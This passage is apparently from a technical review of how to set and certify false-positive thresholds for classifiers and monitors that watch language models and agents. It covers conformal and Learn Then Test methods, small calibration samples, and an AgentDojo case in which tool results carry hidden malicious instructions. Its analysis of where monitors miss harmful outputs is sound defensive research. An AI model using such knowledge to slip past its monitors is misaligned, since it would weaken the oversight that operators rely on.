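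For partial errors, the guarantee only weakly limits the error at any single threshold. In general, an average of at most 1% gives only a 95% upper bound of 20%, by Markov's inequality. The much tighter 2.98% in the table comes from the Beta distribution of ranks, which applies only to yes-or-no alarms.

### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, return to the stronger guarantee, in which the chosen threshold meets the target with confidence 1 − δ. They treat the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that its true FPR exceeds α, and rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold. If k of n negatives raise an alarm at a candidate, the exact p-value is

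p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k).

Testing many candidate thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates, but it requires more negatives. With 100 candidates, the minimum for a 1% target at 95% confidence rises to 757 negatives.

Fixed sequence testing lets the operator test several thresholds without dividing δ among them. The operator chooses the order of the tests before seeing the data, runs each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. For a threshold on the FPR, the natural order runs from the strictest candidate downwards. The true FPR never falls as the threshold is lowered, so the thresholds whose FPR exceeds the target come last. To certify any of these, the operator must certify the highest of them, which happens with probability at most δ.

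With binomial p-values and a fine enough grid, the last threshold to pass this procedure is the one the ranked-score rule chooses. At the strictest candidate there are no alarms, so p = (1 − α)^n. Each time the threshold drops below another calibration score, the alarm count k rises by one and p rises with it. For the operator with 100 prompts and a 1% target, the first p-value is already 0.366, so the procedure certifies no threshold and the operator abstains.

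The general recipe in *Learn then Test* uses a different p-value, based on the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which is valid for any loss between 0 and 1. When no negative raises an alarm, it equals the binomial p-value, so the minimum for a 1% target is still 299 negatives. It is stricter once any negative raises an alarm. For example, using the second-highest score as the threshold requires 573 negatives with Hoeffding–Bentkus and 473 with the exact binomial. Ordinary alarms are either raised or not, so the exact binomial applies and there is no reason to use the stricter p-value.

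Learn Then Test adds something new when an operator wants to limit several risks together or has more than one setting to choose. The study of robot monitors uses it to limit both the FPR and the share of failures that the monitor misses early in a run. The procedure picks the passing threshold with the highest early detection on the calibration set, and abstains if none passes. This selection is valid because the guarantee covers all the passing thresholds at once.

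### Both guarantees on language models

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of guarantee to monitors that check a language model's answer as it is generated. An outside model scores how safe or correct the answer looks after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. One version sets the threshold by conformal risk control, and the other uses a Hoeffding–Bentkus upper confidence bound, which gives the high-probability guarantee.

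In one experiment, two models attempted problems from the MATH dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B-Instruct 26%. A false alarm meant flagging a correct solution. Over ten runs, the conformal threshold kept the false-alarm rate below the target on average, and the confidence-bound threshold kept it below the target with the stated confidence. The conformal threshold caught more wrong solutions, as expected from a less cautious rule. With both thresholds, the alarm usually came about halfway through a solution.

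Both versions also kept false alarms under control on two sets of harmful conversations, but detection depended heavily on the scoring model. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scorer had been trained on the same dataset. It stayed below 80% on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where Schirmer and colleagues used the general-purpose safety classifier Llama Guard. When they replaced the outside scorer on MATH with Mistral's own probabilities for its words, detection at a false-alarm rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

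These results are good evidence that the methods work with language models, but little evidence of how well they work at very low targets. The comparison of scorers used targets from 5% to 50%, and Schirmer and colleagues do not state how many calibration examples they used.

The e-valuator, a competing method in their experiments, shows the risk of relying on an assumption. At each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be for a wrong solution than for a correct one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. If the ratio were exact, the false-alarm rate would be at most α, with no minimum number of negatives. In practice, the ratio has to be learned from calibration data, and on Mistral the e-valuator exceeded its targets of 5% and 10%. A second version, which sets the cut-off from the highest ratios seen in separate correct solutions, stayed within both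 targets. Mistral solves few problems, so correct solutions are scarce, but the experiment does not show whether this scarcity caused the failure.

### Assuming a normal distribution

The most familiar assumption is that the negative scores follow a normal distribution. Every score then helps locate the tail, because the mean and standard deviation determine all the percentiles. If the operator knew both exactly, the threshold for a 1% target would be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

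Tong and colleagues used this assumption for the lung cancer data, which had 31 mesothelioma patients, fewer than the 59 the ranked-score rule needed. They warn that inserting the estimated mean and standard deviation into the formula would give a threshold without a high probability of meeting the target, so they use upper confidence bounds for both. The bound on the mean comes from held-out patients in the scarce class. They also assume that patients' measurements vary in the same way in each class, which lets them use training patients from both classes to bound the standard deviation. The guarantee requires a large enough total sample. Tong and colleagues say this condition is impossible to check but reasonable to assume when the other class is large.

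An operator who has only the scores can use a textbook tolerance factor. For a 1% target at 95% confidence, this sets the threshold 2.68 standard deviations above the sample mean with 100 negatives, and 3.30 with 20. The 20 prompts from a single source are therefore enough to set a threshold for 1%, whereas without assumptions they could support no target below 13.9%.

Distributions that look alike in the middle can differ in the tail. The logistic distribution, for example, is bell-shaped like the normal but has slightly heavier tails. If both have the same mean and standard deviation, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate under the normal gives 4.8% under the logistic. A threshold set for 1% gives 1.4%, and one set for 0.1% gives 0.37%, nearly four times the target. With 100 scores, the operator can roughly check the fit at 5%, where the choice of distribution hardly matters. The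 operator can't check it at 0.1%, where the choice matters a great deal, because a sample that small usually has no scores that high.

A small group of unusual negatives is even harder to spot. Suppose 98% of benign prompts have normally distributed scores, and the other 2%, perhaps questions about computer security, have scores centred four standard deviations higher. A sample of 100 misses the small group entirely 13% of the time. The sampled scores then look normal, so no normality test can reveal the missing group, and a typical threshold, 2.68 standard deviations above the mean, has a true FPR of about 2.2%.

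### A prior on the false-positive rate

A Bayesian operator starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true FPR, and updates it with data. The prior is usually a Beta distribution because the update is simple. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and x of n new negatives raise an alarm at a fixed threshold, the updated distribution is Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every FPR from 0 to 100% equally likely. If none of n negatives raises an alarm, the probability that the FPR exceeds α is then (1 − α)^(n+1). The classical calculation has n in place of n + 1, so the flat prior has the same effect as one extra negative with no alarm. It reduces the minimum number of negatives for a 1% target at 95% from 299 to 298, and with 100 negatives and no alarms, it lowers the upper bound from 2.95% to 2.92%.

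Other priors make a larger difference. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), another common default, puts more weight on rates close to zero, which reduces the minimum to about 190 negatives. This reduction comes entirely from the prior, since the data are the same.

A Beta(1, 199) prior would let the operator accept a 1% target with 95% probability after only 100 negatives without an alarm. This prior has a mean of 0.5% and gives an 86% probability that the FPR is below 1% before any data are seen. It has the same effect as adding 199 imaginary negatives with no alarms.

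Such a prior may be reasonable if it comes from an earlier version of the same product, but 100 negatives are too few to test it well. If the true FPR were 2%, four times the prior's estimate, 13% of samples of that size would still contain no false alarms and would appear to confirm the prior.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory makes a narrower assumption. It leaves the bulk of the distribution alone and models only the scores above a high cut-off u. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which a score exceeds u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution when u is high enough:

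P(S − u > y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here S is the score of a negative example, σ sets the scale and ξ is the shape. If ξ is negative, no negative example can score above u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and very high scores are much more common.

If m of the n negatives score above u, multiplying by m/n gives an estimate of the FPR at any higher threshold. Setting that estimate equal to α and solving gives

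t = u + (σ/ξ)[(m/(nα))^ξ − 1],

or t = u + σ ln(m/(nα)) when ξ is zero.

Suppose 20 of 100 scores lie above u and the target is 0.1%, so that m/(nα) is 200. The threshold is u + 3.3σ if the shape is −0.2, u + 5.3σ if it is 0, and u + 9.4σ if it is 0.2. These shapes are very hard to tell apart with 20 scores. When the true shape is near zero, its maximum-likelihood estimate has a standard error of about 1/√20, or 0.22. Shapes within two standard errors of zero give thresholds from about u + 2σ to u + 22σ.

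If the operator assumes a shape of 0 but the true shape is 0.2, the true FPR at u + 5.3σ is 0.54%, more than five times the target. If the true shape is −0.2, no negative scores above u + 5σ, and the threshold is needlessly high. The operator would need scores well beyond the highest in the sample to distinguish between these cases.

The results also depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose the classifier outputs probabilities, with u = 0.7 and σ = 0.1. For a shape of 0, the formula gives a threshold of 1.23, which no probability can reach, so the classifier would never raise an alarm. Converting probabilities to log-odds removes the upper limit, but it also changes the shape of the tail and therefore the extrapolation.

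A 1% target requires less extrapolation, so the operator is mostly smoothing scores in the sample. With the same 20 scores, the thresholds for the three shapes are u + 2.3σ, u + 3.0σ and u + 4.1σ. These are still point estimates, so meeting the target with a stated confidence requires a further margin.

Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, tested a method of this kind on the reverse problem, keeping the false-negative rate below 1/N, where N is the number of positive examples. They add a margin beyond the most extreme positive in the training data. Rank-based methods give almost no confidence of meeting such low targets. For false positives, a threshold set at the highest of 100 negative scores meets a 0.1% target only 9.5% of the time.

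They calculate the margin from roughly the √N most extreme examples. They assume the tail is not heavy, because a heavy tail would often make the margin too wide for the classifier to be useful. They use a statistical test to choose between an exponential tail and one with an end point, and each case has its own formula for the margin.

On records of Brazilian public employees, including 428 positive cases of corruption, simple thresholds set at the most extreme training values missed an average of 1.6 of the roughly 86 positives in each test set. One version of the new method missed 0.1, but it correctly cleared only 860 of some 60,500 negatives, about half as many as the simple thresholds. On a small cervical cancer dataset, the simple thresholds missed fewer positives (0.2 versus 0.3) and cleared more negatives (12.6 versus 8.5) than the same version of the method.

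The corruption result is encouraging, but the dataset is too small to confirm a rate below 1/N. Each training set had about 342 positives, so the target rate was below 0.29%. Even zero errors on all 428 positives would give a 95% upper bound of 0.70%. Gruffaz and colleagues also ran simulations in which the method met its very low targets, but mainly with distributions that fit its assumptions. They acknowledge that these assumptions are difficult and sometimes impossible to verify, and they treat the target as a design guide rather than a rate the method must achieve.

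The paper also lists sensitivity to label errors as a limitation, because the method starts from the most extreme example. An operator with 100 supposedly benign prompts would have the same problem, since one mislabelled attack could get the highest score and raise the threshold for every later input.

### Straight ROC curves

It is also possible to make an assumption about the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The logit of a rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. If the curve is straight when both rates are on the logit scale, then

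logit(TPR) = a + b · logit(FPR).

An operator could estimate a and b at FPRs between, say, 5% and 20%, and extend the line to predict the detection rate at 0.1%. The relationship is exact if the scores of both classes follow logistic distributions, or would after some rescaling that preserves their order.

Small samples make it hard to distinguish this line from other plausible curves. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of attacks at a 10% FPR. With b = 1, the logit line predicts 65% detection at a 5% FPR, while a model with normally distributed scores and equal spread in both classes predicts 68%. At a 0.1% FPR, the logit line predicts 3.5% and the normal model 16.7%. To tell the models apart at a 5% FPR, the operator would have to measure a difference of three percentage points in detection at a threshold that only about five of 100 negatives exceed. Sampling error in that count alone leaves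 the odds of a false alarm uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction.

Before anyone labels thousands of negatives, the line can help the operator judge whether a classifier is likely to catch enough positives at a 0.1% FPR to justify that work. Even if the line is right, it does not provide a threshold. If every score doubles, the threshold doubles too, but the ROC curve, like the AUROC, stays the same. To use the predicted TPR, the operator must still find the score that only 0.1% of negatives exceed, which takes thousands of negatives or one of the assumptions about their tail.

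## Experiments that redraw the calibration set

An operator usually sees only one calibration set, but researchers can produce many by simulating data or repeatedly splitting a large labelled set at random. They set a threshold on each one and count how often the threshold misses the target false-positive rate. Since the classifier and the population stay fixed, the thresholds differ only because of sampling error.

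### A simulation with a known answer

Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them negatives. Negative scores followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and positive scores followed the same distribution shifted up by 2. Because they knew these distributions, they could calculate each threshold's true FPR exactly.

The usual quantile rule was tested first, with a 5% target. About half of the 1,000 thresholds had a true FPR above 5%, as the Beta distribution predicts. With 500 negatives, the rule sets the threshold at the 26th-highest score, which has a 55% chance of giving a true FPR above 5%.

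Five-fold cross-validation did no better. It divides the negatives into five groups and averages their FPRs. When there is no classifier to train and the groups are the same size, this average equals the FPR on the whole sample.

They also chose thresholds from an ROC curve drawn on a separate test set, taking the point with the highest realised FPR that did not exceed 5%. About 30% of these thresholds still had a true FPR above the target. A test set used to choose a threshold is a calibration set, so its realised FPR is no longer an independent check.

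The ranked-score rule performed as expected in a larger simulation. Tong and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on data from two models, keeping about 250 negatives in each dataset to set the threshold. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, the rule sets the threshold at the seventh-highest of their scores. Under the Beta distribution, the FPR should average 2.79%, with a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points, and exceed the target in 3.1% of datasets. Across the twelve combinations of classifier and data model, the average FPR was 2.78% to 2.82%, the standard deviation was 1.01 to 1.09 points, and the FPR exceeded the target in 2.0% to 3.6% of datasets. The type of classifier made almost no difference, which is consistent with the theory.

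The more conservative threshold catches fewer positives. In the first simulation, a threshold with a true FPR of exactly 5% catches 64% of positives, while one with a true FPR of 2.8% catches 54%.

Repeating the split between training and calibration made the results more stable. With 15 splits and a majority vote, at most 0.5% of the combined classifiers missed the target. Average detection hardly changed, but it varied less from one dataset to the next.

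### Random splits of real data

*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (Samaraweera and Shekhar, 2026) tests a detector for watermarked text. The watermark is a hidden statistical pattern, created by nudging a model towards a secret list of words as it describes an image. A negative is a description without the watermark.

They split 1,000 unwatermarked descriptions, all negatives, at random 20 times, each time using 200 to set the threshold and 800 to measure the FPR. With a 5% target, the realised FPR averaged 4.84% but ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 points. The detection rate averaged 77.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

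Sampling error is enough to explain the spread in FPRs. Depending on how the software handles quantiles, the threshold is close to the tenth- or eleventh-highest of the 200 scores. The true FPR at that score follows a Beta distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 or 1.6 points, and measuring it on 800 negatives adds noise of about 0.8 points. Together, these give a standard deviation of 1.7 or 1.8 points. A standard deviation estimated from 20 splits is uncertain by about 16%, so the observed 1.82 points fits well. To meet the 5% target with 95% confidence, the threshold would have to be the fifth-highest score, which has an expected FPR of 2.5%.

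Samaraweera and Shekhar also report one set of thresholds for three targets, with realised FPRs of 2.1% for a 1% target, 7.4% for 5%, and 12.5% for 10%. A calibration sample with unusually low scores near the top can make all three thresholds too low, so the three failures are not independent.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) shows the same pattern. It applies conformal prediction to answers that several language models reach by debating. Over 20 random splits, the sets of possible answers left out the correct answer in 4.4% to 5.6% of cases on average, close to the 5% target. The standard deviation between splits was 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points, and the rate generally varied more in smaller subject areas.

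Setting the threshold on the observed rate can fail more than half the time for some other error rates. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, studied systems that either accept an input or pass it to a person, and limited the share of accepted inputs that are errors. With 200 simulated calibration examples and a 5% limit, thresholds set on the observed error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. This error rate can rise and fall as the threshold moves, so the most permissive threshold that appears acceptable is often one where the observed rate is low by chance. The FPR can only move in one direction as the threshold rises, which keeps the failure rate of the quantile rule closer to half.

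Thresholds based on exact binomial bounds never exceeded the 5% limit in these trials, but they accepted less than 1% of inputs on average, and almost any rule can avoid errors by abstaining that often. The result at a 10% limit is more informative, because the exact method had no failures while accepting 55% of inputs on the simulated data with the fewest errors.

Redrawing also shows roughly how large sampling error can be, which helps to identify failures with another cause. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to score emails for phishing. They set a threshold for a 1% FPR using 1,705 legitimate emails, but it flagged 4.0% of 3,911 other legitimate emails from the same collection. With samples this large, sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points. The handling of ties is the more likely cause, since Claude gave only 11 distinct scores.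 A conformal threshold set on another 2,000 legitimate emails, with ties counted conservatively, flagged 0.8%.

Bista and colleagues also showed that finer scores can improve detection. Averaging three answers from GPT-4o instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. At the conformal threshold for a 1% target FPR, detection rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the realised FPR stayed at about 0.5%.

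### Thresholds set on the training data

A classifier often scores its own training examples differently from new ones, so a threshold set on the training examples can exceed the target error rate far more often than sampling error alone would predict. Tong and colleagues showed this with tumour samples from 498 neuroblastoma patients, 176 of them at high risk. They repeatedly split the data into training and test sets, aiming to misclassify at most 10% of high-risk patients with 90% confidence.

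With the threshold set on the training scores, a random forest missed the target in every split and misclassified an average of 53% of high-risk test patients. A penalised logistic regression missed it in 94% of splits. With the threshold set by the ranked-score rule on held-out patients, the random forest missed the target in 11% of splits and the logistic regression in 7%. The 11% is slightly above the permitted 10%, but each test set had only about 44 high-risk patients, so noise in the measured error rates could explain the excess.

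*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a tool that screens training data for machine-written text. The tool measures how far a text's statistics, such as the variety of its vocabulary, are from the average for clean text. In each of six domains, the researchers fitted the tool to 15 clean documents and first set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those same documents' scores. On new clean documents, the FPR was 21.1% in three domains (encyclopaedic, legal and clinical text) against a target of 5%. In the other three, it ranged from zero to 10%.

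Myakala and colleagues then set the threshold by bootstrap, drawing repeated samples from data already collected, in this case a separate pool of 100 clean documents. The FPR fell to between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six domains. They credit both the bootstrap and the separate pool, but because they changed both together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Simple calculations suggest that the new pool was enough without any bootstrap, since the ordinary 95th percentile of 100 new documents has an expected FPR of 5% to 6%. With only 15 new documents, the expected FPR would be 6.25% if the threshold were the highest score and 12.5% if it were the second-highest. Reusing the 15 fitting documents raises the FPR further, because the tool has already fitted its average and spread to them, so they lie closer to that average than new documents do. If the three statistics were normally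 distributed, about 21% of new documents would lie beyond the 95th percentile of the fitting documents' distances. The close match with the observed 21.1% is partly luck, since the statistics are not normal and the tool uses an adjusted estimate of their spread.

The evidence is also limited because the test sets are small and not very realistic. Each FPR is based on 90 decisions, from 30 test documents under each of three random seeds. If those decisions were independent, an observed 4.4% would have a 95% interval from about 1% to 11%. The source code came from the project's own repository, and the documents in every other domain were generated from templates.

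### Splits that leave too few negatives

A random split can also leave too few examples of the scarce class to set any threshold. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that decides which lung cancer patients can skip human review. The error to limit is letting a patient who will die within two years skip review, so the patients who died, only 28 of the 123, correspond to a safety classifier's negatives.

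The conformal method that sets a separate threshold for each class needs at least nine deaths in the calibration set for a 10% limit. Li and colleagues drew 31 calibration patients at random, of whom about seven died on average. In 76.6% of splits, eight or fewer died, so the method could not set a finite threshold and sent every patient to review.

Averages over such splits are misleading because they combine splits where the system abstains with splits where it has a working threshold. Over 1,000 splits with one of the two risk models, the system on average sent 95.2% of patients to review and released 2.0% of those who died. All the releases came from the 23.4% of splits with a finite threshold. In those splits, the system must have reviewed about 79% of patients and released about 8.5% of those who died, which is much closer to the 10% limit.

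Researchers should therefore fix the number of scarce examples in each calibration set. Here, the calibration set needs at least nine deaths, which leaves at most 19 of the dataset's 28 for adjusting the scores and testing the system. Ordinary stratified splitting, which preserves the class proportions, would have put only seven deaths in every calibration set of 31 patients, so every split would have failed. Enlarging Li and colleagues' calibration set to 61 patients also reduced failures. Only 1.0% of splits then had too few deaths, but the test set shrank from 61 patients to 31. For 95% confidence in a 10% limit, the ranked-score rule would need 29 deaths, one more than the whole dataset contains.

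The same can happen with a safety classifier. Suppose an operator needs 59 negatives for a 5% target and draws 118 examples at random from a large pool in which half the examples are harmless. About 46% of such draws will contain fewer than 59 negatives. The operator should draw the negatives separately.

Sometimes the calibration set is too small for any split to help. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, the real-robot experiments had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs at a time, too few for Learn Then Test to certify a limit on false alarms together with any target for early detection in at least half of the trials. Even 14 successes are too few to certify an FPR below 19% at 95% confidence.

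### What the bootstrap can add

To make a bootstrap resample of 100 scores, an operator draws from those scores 100 times with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The operator can set a threshold on each of thousands of resamples to see how sensitive the threshold is to individual prompts.

Resampling cannot replace missing examples from the tail. Every resampled score is one of the original 100, so neither an average nor a percentile of the resampled thresholds can exceed the highest original score. A threshold set at that score has only a 63% chance of meeting a 1% target, so resampling cannot give the operator 95% confidence that the target is met.

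Resampling often lowers the threshold, because about 37% of resamples leave out the highest score. If the three highest scores are 0.97, 0.91 and 0.74, as in the earlier example, the average highest score across resamples is about 0.92. Some versions of the bootstrap add random noise to each score, which can produce values above the maximum, but choosing the amount of noise means making an assumption about the tail.

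The bootstrap is safer when the sample contains several scores above the threshold. With SynthSentry's 100 documents and a 5% target, about five scores are above the threshold. At a 1% target, the bootstrap thresholds flagged between 0% and 2.2% of test documents, but even zero false alarms in 90 independent decisions would be consistent with a true FPR of up to 3.3%.

*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), on stopping a language model's reasoning once its answer can be detected, recommends the threshold chosen most often across 100 random splits. On a set of maths problems, the most common threshold appeared in 94% of splits for one model but only 44% for another. Taking the most common value reduces the influence of any one split, but agreement between splits is weak evidence that a threshold is right, because two random halves of a dataset share, on average, half of their examples, and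 neither can contain a kind of problem missing from the full dataset.

### What redrawing cannot show

If no scores are tied, the spread of realised FPRs across random splits depends only on the sizes of the calibration and test sets and the rank used for the threshold, because every assignment of examples to the two sets is equally likely, whatever the scores mean. A detector that gave the 1,000 watermark-free descriptions random scores would have produced the same expected spread as the real one. Agreement with the Beta distribution is a good check of the software, but it doesn't show whether the examples resemble future traffic.

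Each redraw also reflects how researchers collected the original data. Li and colleagues started with 211 patients and excluded 88 because their data or follow-up was incomplete. Repeatedly splitting the remaining data cannot show how the system would perform on patients like those excluded, and Li and colleagues say that their repeated splits are not external validation.

To see what random splits miss, Zhou and Wang simulated six groups with different score distributions and error rates. When they mixed all six into both calibration and test sets, the exact binomial method never exceeded a 10% limit in 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 27.

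## Which examples count as independent negatives

A file of 300 negatives may contain fewer than 300 independent draws. Suppose an operator who needs 299 negatives for a 1% target writes 30 prompts and has a language model paraphrase each one nine times. If one version of a prompt scores high, the other nine probably will too, so the file provides much less evidence than 300 prompts from different users would. The same is true of prompts built from a shared template, turns of one conversation, and repeated runs of one agent task.

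### The design effect

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. If the results within a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation. If they are unrelated, every question counts. The usual formula for cases in between is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of rows in a group. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, defines ρ, the intraclass correlation, as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

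For the 30 prompts with ten versions each, a modest ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9. The 300 rows then count as about 158 independent negatives, roughly half of what a 1% target needs. At the same ρ, larger groups reduce the effective sample further. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 25 rows per group leave 29% of the nominal sample.

Measured correlations can be higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, has 20 rows per prompt and a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 rows count as about 407 independent rows.

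An operator should calculate ρ from negatives alone. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains why for a model that judges the same answers repeatedly. An accurate model accepts most correct answers and rejects most incorrect ones, so pooling the two classes makes its repeated judgments look highly correlated even if they are independent within each class.

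### Why the formula is rough in the tail

The design effect corrects a variance, but the ranked-score rule depends on the probability that a sample contains no prompts from the top of the distribution. Kaur therefore describes putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula as a heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary between groups.

If the 300 paraphrases were independent, a threshold at the highest score would meet a 1% target with 95% confidence. With ρ = 0.1, the confidence is 80% using the effective sample size and 88% using the beta-binomial model. If instead three of the 30 families consist of exact copies and all the other rows are independent, the file contains 273 independent prompts and the confidence is 94%. The average correlation is still 0.1 in this case, so ρ alone doesn't determine the confidence.

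The relevant ρ is also hard to estimate, because it describes whether members of a family land in the top 1% together, and a sample of 300 has only about three rows in the top 1%. It may differ from how closely the members' scores agree near the median.

Anglin tested corrections for grouped data by simulating a classifier that was right 90% of the time, with ρ near 0.1. With 20 people contributing about 30 texts each, a 95% interval based on the effective sample size contained the true rate 93.0% of the time. A further adjustment for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. These results are encouraging for a 10% FPR, but Anglin did not test rates near 1%.

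Drawing one row at random from each family is safer. This restores the exchangeability that conformal methods need, although *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) warns that the result can vary a lot because it discards so much data. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) reduces this variation by averaging the results of many draws, but its guarantee then allows twice the nominal error rate. The averaging method also needs more than 99 families for a 1% target, however many rows each family contains.

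With 30 families, an operator cannot show at 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 9.5%. This limit applies if the classifier will receive prompts from new families. If a product only sends prompts built from the same 30 templates, randomly sampled requests are independent draws from the population the classifier will receive, and an operator can count each one.

### The unit changes the target

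An operator also has to choose the unit for counting false alarms, such as prompts or responses. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

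For false alarms, the difference between units can be large. Suppose an agent's monitor scores every step, and a person reviews the run if any step raises an alarm. If each of n harmless steps has a false-positive rate p and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A 5% rate per step becomes 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty.

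Steps in one run are rarely independent. Gao shows that, without any assumption about dependence, a false-positive rate of p per step allows a rate anywhere from p to np for a run of n steps. For ten steps at 5% each, the rate per run is 5% if the same runs raise a false alarm at every step, and 50% if no run raises more than one. Collecting more individual steps can't narrow this range, because they don't show how false alarms cluster within runs.

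### Calibrating on the highest score

The solution is to calibrate on the highest score from each harmless run, as in the robot monitors that used the conformal rule. The ranked-score rule also works on these highest scores. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be independent.

Setting the threshold from each run's maximum score need not take more data than setting it from individual steps. To keep the false-positive rate for ten-step runs within 5%, however the steps depend on one another, an operator could limit the rate for each step to 0.5%. That takes 598 independent steps at 95% confidence. Using the maximum scores takes 59 independent runs, or 590 steps.

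The calibration runs must also be as long as the runs in deployment. If a threshold gives a 5% FPR on ten-step runs and the steps are independent, it gives a 22.6% FPR on fifty-step runs.

Repeated attempts at the same task complicate the definition of a negative, because some attempts may be harmful and others harmless. Gao uses the highest score among a task's safe attempts to determine whether the task produces a false alarm, and the highest score among its unsafe attempts to determine whether the monitor detects the harm. A task with both kinds of attempt counts in both the false-positive rate and the detection rate.

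### The web agent with 23 negatives

There can be far fewer independent negatives than scored examples. The test of Gao's monitor for agents in a customer-management program produced 173 valid runs with an average of 13 scored steps each, but the independent unit was the task template, and the calibration set had only 23 negative templates. The lowest target that 23 templates can support at 95% confidence is 12.2%, so the monitor abstained at both the 5% and 10% targets.

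The monitor's AUROC was 0.874, so its scores did help predict which runs would fail. But the monitor had abstained, so Gao does not count its observed FPR of zero as a success.

### One, three, five and ten attempts

Gao also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results containing hidden malicious instructions. The agent attempted each case up to ten times, and a monitor predicted whether the agent would follow them. One monitor used only the text visible to the agent and predictions from another language model. A combined monitor also used the agent's internal activations. The table gives the realised FPR followed by the detection rate, with thresholds recalibrated for each number of attempts.

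| Attempts per case | Text monitor, 5% target | Combined monitor, 5% target | Text monitor, 10% target | Combined monitor, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% / 35.7% | 0% / 14.3% | 8.8% / 64.3% | 11.8% / 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.6% / 19.4% | 0% / 0% | 12.7% / 74.2% | 10.9% / 71.0% |
| 5 | 1.5% / 9.1% | 0% / 3.0% | 12.1% / 66.7% | 10.6% / 66.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% | 20.0% / 57.9% |

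At the 5% target, the text monitor's detection rate falls from 35.7% with one attempt to 5.3% with ten. This is partly because more safe attempts give each case more chances of a high score, which raises the threshold. More unsafe attempts also give more chances of a high score, but here that did not offset the higher threshold.

The size of the fall is less certain. The text monitor detected five of 14 cases with one attempt and two of 38 with ten, and Gao made this comparison after the main test. Gao also repeated the single-attempt analysis with all ten random seeds, but only four had enough calibration negatives for a 5% threshold. The detection rate across those four ranged from 4.8% to 35.7%, and the table's one-attempt row shows the highest. At the 10% target, which all ten seeds could support, the rate ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%.

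The ten-attempt result applies to a system that may attempt a task ten times. It doesn't apply to a system that runs each task once, or to one that stops at the first alarm and so never makes the later attempts. Repeated attempts don't explain why the FPR was 20% at the 10% target, because calibration already used the highest score over ten attempts.

### Requests shared between datasets

Related examples can also appear on both sides of a split. Anglin recommends putting all of one person's texts on the same side, because a classifier can learn the habits of people in its training data and then perform better on their other texts than on a stranger's.

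Gao found overlap of this kind in a published dataset for predicting whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. Of the 969 requests in the test set, 207 also appeared in the official training data, and 52 of those were in the part Gao had used for calibration. He recalculated the results on the 762 unseen requests, keeping the original thresholds.

Removing repeated requests made little difference to the activation monitor's performance. At the 5% target, its FPR went from 1.83% to 1.80% and its detection rate from 71.9% to 70.6%. At the 10% target, its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.4% and its detection rate from 77.8% to 76.6%. Gao matched requests by a hash, a code computed from the exact text, so the check would not have removed close paraphrases.

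### Harmful examples among the negatives

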